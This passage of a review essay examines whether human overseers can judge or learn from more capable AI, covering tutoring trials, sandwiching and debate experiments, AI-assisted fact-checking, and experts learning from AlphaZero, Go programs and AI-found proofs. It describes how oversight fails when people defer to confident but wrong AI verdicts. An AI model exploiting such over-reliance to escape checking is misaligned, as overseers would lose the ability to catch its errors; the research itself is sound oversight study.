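The other two trials found no benefit. In Bassner and colleagues' trial, programming students learned no more from a tutor that guided them than from ordinary ChatGPT. In Nottingham, Franco and colleagues gave some of the Esperanto students advice on using ChatGPT to learn. Those students pasted fewer questions into it but did no better in the exam.

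Fan points out that even these experiments randomised only the tool or the instructions. A student can click through hints without thinking, or study a finished answer closely. The experiments therefore show that the design of the help can change what people learn, but not that it does so by changing who does the thinking.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, came closer to testing this by varying the points deducted for help. They asked 124 adults with university degrees to put six objects in order using a set of clues. In the middle of the session, some participants could give up part of their score to see where one object belonged. The help was simulated and always correct. Participants asked for it about twice as often when the deduction was small.

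Everyone then worked alone. People who had received no help had improved by 1.95 correct placements a minute since the start, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This order is consistent with getting answers interfering with learning, but the evidence is weak because the difference between no help and cheap help passed only a lenient statistical test. The best predictor of improvement was the share of their time people had spent working on a puzzle before asking for help. How often they asked did not matter once Wu and colleagues accounted for this. But people chose how long to think before asking, so this result has the same weakness as the earlier ones.

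Some results do not fit the explanation. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), Lira and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. Those who used the tool put in less effort but wrote better letters without it a day later. In a second experiment, people who were only shown an AI-written letter, which they could not edit, improved as much as those who used the tool.

This looks like the benefit of worked examples that Sweller and colleagues describe. Fischer and colleagues' results are also consistent with that explanation. Students in Berlin who had an AI tutor throughout an economics session scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only a textbook. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the textbook group, a difference that could be due to chance.

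The explanation therefore needs to be narrower. People may not need to produce the work themselves if they study the AI's work closely enough to learn from it. This is more encouraging for overseers than the usual explanation, since their job is to read an AI's work. But reading it to decide whether to approve it may not be enough. Participants in Lira and colleagues' trial were practising a skill, and each letter was an example of what they were trying to learn. An overseer reading a flawed program has to know it is flawed before she can learn anything useful from it.

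The overseer could also judge first and then have the AI comment on her judgement. Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement with 968 people who practised responding to others with empathy. The AI assessed their attempts and told them how to improve. Their performance rose by 0.98 SD on most of the measures, much more than is usual with AI tutoring. However, empathic replies may be unusually easy to improve with a few rules, and for technical work the AI's comments would have to be correct.

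### Small trials and missing results

The published average is probably too high. Researchers are more likely to publish a trial that found a clear effect, and small trials find one only when the effect is large or chance exaggerates it. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI in mathematics teaching that is updated as new studies appear, puts the average gain at 0.42 SD, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.72. But as Fan notes, it found signs of substantial publication bias. Its search also covered studies without random assignment, which may be another reason its average is more than twice the 0.19 SD that Contractor and Reyes found.

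Their average may have the same problem, since their method does not correct for unpublished results. Three of the 14 trials found a gain above 0.5 SD, and all three had fewer than 200 participants. The four with more than 500 participants found effects between −0.19 and 0.26 SD. The small trials also covered different subjects, such as dentistry and engineering, so the pattern does not prove that disappointing results went unpublished. Still, it suggests that an overseer's manager should plan for a gain of 0.2 SD or less rather than 0.4.

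Most of the trials are too small to detect an effect of that size. A trial with two equal groups needs about 800 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD. Fan cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet a minimum standard. A small trial that finds no difference between two kinds of AI help, such as hints and full answers, is therefore weak evidence that they work equally well.

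Most trials are also short, and many test people on the same day they study. The longest delay was in a trial by Barcaui, which gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Contractor and Reyes found a gain from AI after a week. The two trials differed in their participants, tasks and ways of using AI, and nobody has tested the same learners after both delays, so it is unclear whether the benefit of AI turns into a loss over time.

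Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. This was a much longer period, but Yao could not see whether they used AI. Yao instead looked for traces that AI might leave, such as solving more problems at the first attempt, though better programmers also do this. After ChatGPT appeared, users with more of these traces improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Yao suggests that contests without AI select people who use AI to support their practice. If so, that would be an argument for testing overseers without AI before relying on them.

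### Would newer models teach better?

Nearly all these trials used models that are now far behind the best. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, and Contractor and Reyes used GPT-4o. Even in Sierra Leone, pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for only the last three. Newer models make fewer mistakes and can explain harder material. They could also detect confusion earlier or keep a record of what a learner found difficult in earlier sessions.

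But model quality does not seem to have been the main limit. Bastani and colleagues got different results from the same model by changing its instructions. In Tennessee, pupils rarely asked Khanmigo anything, so better answers would have made little difference to most of them. The help in Wu and colleagues' study was never wrong, yet participants who could get it cheaply improved no more than people without it.

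A more capable AI could lead people to learn less. In Contractor and Reyes's model, a student delegates her essay when the AI's version is good enough compared with what she could write herself. As the AI improves, more students delegate, including those who would have learned the most from doing the work. Designers can counter this by having the AI withhold answers, as Khanmigo does, but an overseer with a deadline can get the answers from another chatbot.

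Newer models should help most in subjects that older ones could not explain correctly, which include much of what overseers have to judge. None of these trials covered such subjects. They covered school mathematics, introductory science, basic programming and other material that teachers already understood well, and the test writers knew the right answers.

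## Experiments in which AI helps people do or judge expert work

These experiments test people while they have AI help, whereas the tutoring trials tested them after it was taken away. The tasks are either work that normally takes an expert or the overseer's own job of judging an AI's answers. AI help usually raises people's scores, but the AI would often have scored higher by itself, and few of the researchers checked whether people had learned anything.

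### Novices with a model

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology questions to 57 people with little or no experience in the field. Some could use several of the leading language models of mid-2025, while the controls had only the internet. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% for the controls and just over 17% for the people with models. Zhang and colleagues describe the people with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds (right answers per wrong answer).

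The researchers also had scores for four of the eight tests from experts working without AI, and the novices with models beat the experts on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' lead may come from having more time.

On most of the tests, however, the best model scored higher alone than the novices who were using it. On one test of molecular biology, the novices with models scored 25% and a model alone scored 49%. The clearest exception was a test on which the novices scored 28% and the best model 21%, but the researchers stopped using that test early because some participants had found questions from it posted in full online.

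The models gave no detectable advantage on one task, where the researchers gave both groups the key research paper. The controls scored 58% and the people with models scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that on the other tasks the models mainly helped people find the right source. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable than the others.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work either with models and the internet or with the internet alone. Each person had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks without human guidance. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

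So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. On the one task where they compared heavier and lighter users of the models, they detected no advantage for heavier users. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

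Neither result means that a model turns a novice into an expert. An expert can tell when an answer is wrong, and the novices mostly could not. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with models averaged only about 45% when they said they were completely confident. The controls were even more overconfident, averaging about 35%. Those who deferred to the models more also tended to score higher, but deferring is no use to an overseer, whose job is to notice when the model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues also don't report testing anyone without the models afterwards, so we don't know what the participants could later have explained on their own.

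### Judging a model by talking to it

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment on oversight itself, with more encouraging results. It used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the participants but less than the experts, so researchers can score the participants against answers the experts have already settled. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialist subjects and, under a five-minute limit, questions about 5,000-word stories. They could chat with a model that often got the answers wrong.

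| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, which is what oversight requires. But these figures come from only four people per task. In each group, the researchers excluded a fifth person who had beaten the model without help, because the design requires people who know less than the model.

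They also showed participants the right answer after each question, but accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the 100 questions. The questions covered too many subjects for the answers to teach participants much about any of them. Participants could still have become better at questioning the model, but there is little sign that they did.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if they exchanged more than one message with the model about it. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model.

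Rough arithmetic shows that this could be enough. The exam questions had four options, so people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or about 57%, which is what the participants scored alone. The model was also right 57.2% of the time when asked directly. If people kept the answers they knew and copied the model on the rest, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, almost exactly what they scored with the model. This assumes that the model is equally accurate on the questions people can't answer, but it is probably less accurate on those.

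A person can follow this strategy without being able to judge any of the model's output. It also stops working once the model can answer nearly every question she can, because she has no answers to add.

### Debate and a harder comparison

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on debate. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consulting a single adviser when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this situation, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. When judges and debaters have the same information, debate does not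 consistently help. A hidden text may make the judge's task easier because the debaters can tell her facts she has no other way to learn.

These results also depend on what the researchers compared debate with. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right only half the time. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and therefore became less accurate. A developer is more likely to ask the model for its own best answer. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method had done better than people who were given only a leading model's best answer.

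In one study, 192 people answered two-option questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could chat with GPT-3.5, which the researchers told them was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a very short debate. This did not make them significantly more accurate overall, although they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

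The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online, or about 16 hours per person. For each question, they all saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of AI-written questions to investigate, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, so a better list might have worked.

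The research also made people more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think people became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the answer, even if that part did not settle the question. An overseer who checks ten easy claims in a report and finds them all true could likewise become too confident in the eleventh.

Another ten people did the research without AI and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. A group of ten is too small to show that the AI's answer held people back, but the spread in their scores suggests that the choice of overseer may matter more than the choice between these kinds of help.

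In 2026, Carro and colleagues found a clearer benefit from debate. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Judges who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The scores before the debate were low because about half the judges held a false belief about the subject, so debate helped some of them correct a mistake. But with two options, 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

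Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had read. Some judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. They got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The plausible range for the 58.4% figure is 49% to 67%, which includes the score expected from guessing. The researchers take the result as a sign that the benefit carries over, because the score is close to the one for the debated question, but a larger experiment is needed to confirm this.

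Combining the votes of small groups, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussing the question in a group after the debate did not improve accuracy. However, five models that the researchers tested as judges answered these questions correctly 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate, so asking one of them directly would have been more accurate. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust a model's direct answer, and this experiment can't show how well human judges would do in those cases.

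CriticGPT, the code critic built by McAleese and colleagues, had the same limit. According to Jain and colleagues, it was better than individual people at finding flaws, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues got around this limit by giving people only the cases that the AI was unsure about. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, was accurate. Specially trained fact-checkers had already determined the correct answers. When 475 ordinary online workers judged the sentences without help, their individual judgements were right 75.1% of the time.

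The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence by the share of runs that agreed with this verdict. This worked fairly well, since the AI was usually right when its runs agreed and often wrong when they did not.

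Jain and colleagues then accepted the AI's verdict when more than 62% of its runs agreed, and used people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. They made up 15% of all the sentences, so the gain of about 11 points on them raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they scored, so the method might gain less on new ones.

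The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar benefit from combining separate judgements. Across more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than either alone because people and AI made different mistakes. An overseer who is less accurate than the AI can therefore still be useful, as long as somebody can tell which cases to give her.

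### Why evidence helped and verdicts misled

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 sentences where its confidence was low. One group worked alone, and nine others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often people in three of the groups were right about these sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
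|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right but much worse than people working alone when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Quotations helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong, so they gave the best overall result.

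One explanation is that the AI's quotations were more reliable than its conclusions. Its verdict was wrong on about four in ten of these sentences, but the quotations came word for word from real web pages, so they could still support the right answer when the AI had misread them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that "when the AI was wrong" is an imperfect category, because the AI's evidence may have been sound.

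Another explanation is that people have to think more for themselves if they see only quotations. Suppose the sentence says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the AI finds one page saying construction finished in 1932 and another saying traffic first crossed in 1933. A person who sees only the two quotations has to ask which date counts as the opening. If she also sees a paragraph explaining that 1932 is correct, she can agree without noticing that "opened" could mean either date.

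People spent longer on each sentence when they saw quotations than when they worked alone. But they took longest when they saw only the raw search results, which did not make them significantly more accurate. Extra time alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit, which also depended on the AI picking out the passages that mattered.

Wrong AI verdicts caused statistically clear losses when people also saw the AI's reasoning or confidence, but not when they saw the verdict alone. Seeing the reasoning or confidence may have made the verdict look more trustworthy. Warnings that the AI could be wrong did not prevent the losses. Jain and colleagues offered some people double pay if they got at least 80% right, but those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

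Another group saw two complete arguments for opposite verdicts, much like a one-turn debate. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than people working alone, even when the AI's own verdict was right. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored the arguments.

Jain and colleagues then gave the quotations to 264 people, including some earlier participants, to get enough judgements for a majority vote. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Combining those votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had worked without help.

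### Did the fact-checkers learn?

In a third wave, people working without AI judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first. Quotations no longer helped. On the uncertain sentences, people working alone were right 74.1% of the time, while those who saw the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time. This resembles expertise reversal, although Jain and colleagues measured how well people did with the help, not how much they learned from it.

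The improvement also makes the 91.3% harder to interpret, because the people who had quotations worked later and were more practised than the first-wave people who didn't. In the third wave, when both groups worked at the same time, the combined method scored 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without. Some of the two-point gain therefore probably came from practice, as Jain and colleagues suggest. The earlier comparison on uncertain sentences, 73.3% against 67.3%, is better evidence that quotations help inexperienced people, since those groups also worked at the same time.

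If practice produced the whole rise from 75.1% to 82.7%, it may have taken only a few hours, since most sessions lasted an hour or two and people could take part in several. But some had also done fact-checking for other teams at Google, and the study doesn't give anyone's total practice time.

But the people may have changed too. Jain and colleagues recruited from the same pool each time and do not report how the same individuals did in different waves. Suppose half of the first group had been right 82.7% of the time and the other half 67.5%, which averages 75.1%. If only people like the better half had come back, the average would have risen to 82.7% without anyone learning. The real change was probably less extreme, because the third-wave experiments had about 470 people each, as many as the first. But people who were bad at the task or disliked it had less reason to return.

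They also seem to have worked more slowly. They judged 25.2 sentences an hour in the first wave (about two and a half minutes each) and 13.0 in the third (about four and a half minutes each). The later figure exaggerates the change because it includes people who also had AI output to read. Still, someone who checks a second source will make fewer mistakes even if she is no better at judging sources than before.

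The majority votes might help show whether people learned more about fact-checking or just became less careless. A vote cancels out slips that different people make on different sentences, but not a misunderstanding that most of them share, so new knowledge should have made the votes more accurate too. By one of the study's figures, their accuracy rose only from 84.7% in the first wave to 85.8% in the third, which would suggest that people mainly made fewer slips. But elsewhere the study gives the first-wave figure as 80.6%, which would mean a rise of about five points. The third-wave votes also combined fewer judgements per sentence, which would lower their accuracy.

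Jain and colleagues describe giving people feedback on whether their answers were right only in a short quiz at the start. People can learn something without feedback, because they can tell when a search has found a useful page, but learning which kinds of evidence mislead them would be much harder. The rise of 7.6 points is therefore more likely to overstate the effect of practice than to understate it. An inexpensive experiment could settle the question by following the same people, holding their time per sentence constant and testing them on new sentences.

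### When a team does worse than the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 SD better than people alone, but 0.23 SD worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better in each experiment.

The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, adding the AI improved their performance by 0.46 SD, but when the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54 SD. In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, people were right about photographs of birds 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest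 that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

This fits most of the experiments on oversight. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study knew less than the model and reduced its accuracy. Jain and colleagues gave people the sentences on which people did better than the AI, and the combination outperformed either alone. The average is less useful to an overseer, because results varied enormously between experiments. Recchia and colleagues also point out that the loss disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022 and 2023. Using the higher of two noisy scores as the standard also makes any team look slightly worse than it is.

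Vaccaro and colleagues found no evidence that showing the AI's explanations or confidence made teams better or worse on average. The results from Google DeepMind suggest that the same explanation can help when the AI is right and mislead when it is wrong, so two large effects may cancel out in the average.

An experiment with court cases suggests that people can sometimes work well with an AI that is more accurate than they are. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training, then asked them to check debt cases in which the defendant had not responded and decide whether each case met seven legal requirements. Students who also saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations highlighted in the original documents, were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students without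 the AI and took 26% less time.

The AI alone was more accurate than the unassisted students on all seven requirements. Students with the AI scored slightly higher than the AI alone on six, although the researchers did not show that this advantage was more than chance. These students saw verdicts and explanations as well as quotations, a combination that led fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' experiment to over-rely on the AI. Some students accepted wrong recommendations, but as a group they caught most of the AI's mistakes, probably in part because its recommendations were right about 93% of the time on average. They therefore had far fewer wrong verdicts to resist than there were among the uncertain sentences in the Google DeepMind experiment.

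Accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of work because most of the cases met most of the requirements. Someone who approved everything would have been right about 94% of the time, the same as the students with the AI. The number of defects caught is a more useful measure. The published rates imply that students with the AI caught about 75 of 89 defects, and students without it caught about 67. Students with the AI also raised far fewer false alarms. The AI did help, but it only modestly improved how many defects students caught, which is what matters most to the person being sued.

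The AI saved the most time when students had to find a particular date, amount or address in about 55 pages of documents. A highlighted quotation lets a reviewer check such a fact much faster than she could find it herself. The AI saved less time on tracing who had owned the debt, which took more reasoning, and that saving could have been due to chance. For an overseer, this kind of help is most promising when the evidence fits in a few lines and she already knows what it should show. Eighty minutes was enough for the students to learn what the evidence should show because lawyers and court staff had already worked out exactly what to check.

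## What experts have learned from AI that surpasses them: chess, Go and mathematics

The tutoring trials taught material that teachers already understood, but overseers of very capable AI may have to learn things that no person knows yet. Experts in chess, Go and mathematics have already learned such things from AI. These experts were among the best in the world, so their speed is close to a best case for overseers.

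### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many sequences of moves and picks the one it rates best. Its network represents every position along the way as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for a pattern in those numbers that was stronger in the sequence AlphaZero chose than in the ones it rejected. In mathematical terms, they looked for the vector v that solves

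minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

where zₜ⁺ is the list of numbers after t moves of the chosen sequence and zₜ⁻ is the list after t moves of a rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the total size of the vector's entries, keeps the pattern simple. For ideas that AlphaZero avoids rather than pursues, they reversed the inequality.

Many of these patterns were familiar ideas or worked in only one position. The researchers kept a pattern only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and then find the right moves in new ones. This test removed 97.6% of the patterns. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could describe them just as well.

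Nobody had words for the ideas that were left, so the researchers taught them through puzzles. The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them chose moves in four positions for each of three or four ideas, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations in the same positions, and finally tried new positions that used the same ideas. The paper gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

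| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | Matched it after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52, or from 25% to 46%.

In one puzzle, the natural move was to put White's bishop on a good square immediately. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into chasing it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the good square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, and in some lines White could then give up the queen and still come out ahead. The grandmaster missed this at first, but understood the idea after studying the moves and explained why the pawn was now a weakness. They found none of AlphaZero's four moves for this idea before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

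AlphaZero provided only moves, and the grandmaster worked out the reasons for them, which is probably why four examples could be enough. A club player shown the same moves would see a bishop go forward and come back without understanding why.

If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard and each answer were independent of the others, chance would produce a change this large only about 2% of the time. But the study had no control group, so the new puzzles may have been easier for these players. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general than the ideas themselves. After seeing a dozen solutions that broke the usual principles of chess, a player might start to prefer the less natural move. Schut and colleagues could rule this out for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They could have run the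 same check on the grandmasters by having a second group study random positions.

The score also measures only agreement with AlphaZero. It may understate what players learned, because in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Matching AlphaZero's move is still a fair sign of progress, because AlphaZero is so much stronger than people. But a test of agreement could be seriously misleading in oversight, because an overseer who agrees with an AI more often after a lesson may have learned to judge its work or may only have learned to defer to it.

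### Five years of Go

Professional Go players have had much longer to learn. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and several other leading players in 2017. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American, the quality of the players' decisions stayed about the same for 66 years, then began to rise after AlphaGo's victories. Players also began to introduce new moves earlier in the game.

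AI is the most likely cause of the improvement, because the plateau before it was so long. The records end about five years after the match with Lee, so the improvement took professional players years of work. They also had unusually good conditions for learning, because a program can assess any move immediately, which provides the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought reliable intuition needs.

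The records can't show how much the players understood. A player who memorises the openings a program plays most often will score higher when another program is used to rate the moves. New moves also appear earlier in games than they used to. Memorisation could explain this, since openings are the easiest part of a game to learn by heart, but so could a grasp of new principles.

### Checking the Riemann proof in a day

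In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. In all three, people can use a result they don't understand. A Go player can win with a memorised move, and a mathematician can rely on a theorem without having read its proof. But mathematicians publish their proofs, checks and attempts at explanation, so readers can compare how much mathematicians trust a result with how well they understand it.

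On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude. There was no readable paper, only 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean's main library of mathematics and other Lean users certified the proof as correct. They had checked four things:

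1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in the library, and experts in number theory and Lean had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had tried it.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. No bug in Lean let a false proof through. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and two of them come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

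Only the first check requires anyone to understand number theory, and people had done that work before the proof existed. Computers did most of the rest within hours. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran these checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. One independent checker finished checking the whole proof at 19:05, after running for less than 28 minutes. A major proof usually takes months to check, as Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

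### Understanding it will take longer

After the certification, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge did not fully understand the proof either. He wrote that Claude had far outpaced him towards the end, and that he had little mastery of one of the subjects the proof draws on.

Experts could still see the outline of the argument almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide published online, divides it into 14 components and finds one hard step among them. That step shows that certain combinations of sums over prime numbers stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε), for arbitrarily small ε, at every x in some very long stretches from Y to Y^(3/2). If the Riemann hypothesis were false, the sums would have to exceed such a bound somewhere. Mathematicians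 understand this implication well, but it is harder to understand why the bound holds.

AI helped with the outline but much less with the hard step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a study guide to the proof, written with three AI systems. The first version, dated the day after the release, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality in the traditional style of the field. It reduces the inequality itself to thirteen other statements but proves none of them outright. The guide's rapid growth is weak evidence of how fast anyone learned, because AI can write pages faster than a mathematician can absorb them.

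On 25 November a much shorter proof appeared in lsernau's *grh-lean*, a public code repository. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it. At one minute per line, the original would take about 283,000 hours to read. The new proof would take about 1,270 hours, which is at least possible for one person. But Lean code is written for a computer to check, so reading every line might still not reveal the main idea.

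The number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A specialist could therefore give a talk on it after eleven days, but full understanding is much further off. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

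The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something is a proof only if people can share it, understand it and gain insight from it. That is a good account of what mathematicians want from proofs, but it doesn't make the Riemann hypothesis any less certain. Anyone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on the certificate alone.

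### Results that experts took in faster

On 20 July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables that disproves the Jacobian conjecture. It was found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Roughly, the idea was that if the same simple test shows such a map to be reversible near every point, then the whole map is reversible. A mathematician can check the counterexample with ordinary algebra, by calculating one determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, date their computer check to the same day.

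By the next day, the mathematician Terence Tao had posted an explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Everyone can see that the counterexample works, but experts can so far explain only part of its form. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show in *Jacobian Conjecture* that a few simple properties explain which terms appear in the formula, but they leave the numbers in front of those terms as an open problem.

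Specialists in algorithms also quickly simplified proofs produced by AI. On 5 October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published faster algorithms for two standard problems, one of which, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. They had simplified and strengthened a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model. Three weeks later OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

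People who can improve a proof usually understand much of it, so these are the best examples of fast learning from AI in mathematics. It is still hard to tell how fast the learning was, because a paper's date doesn't show how long its authors had already spent on the model's proof, and researchers can now ask an AI to simplify a proof for them.

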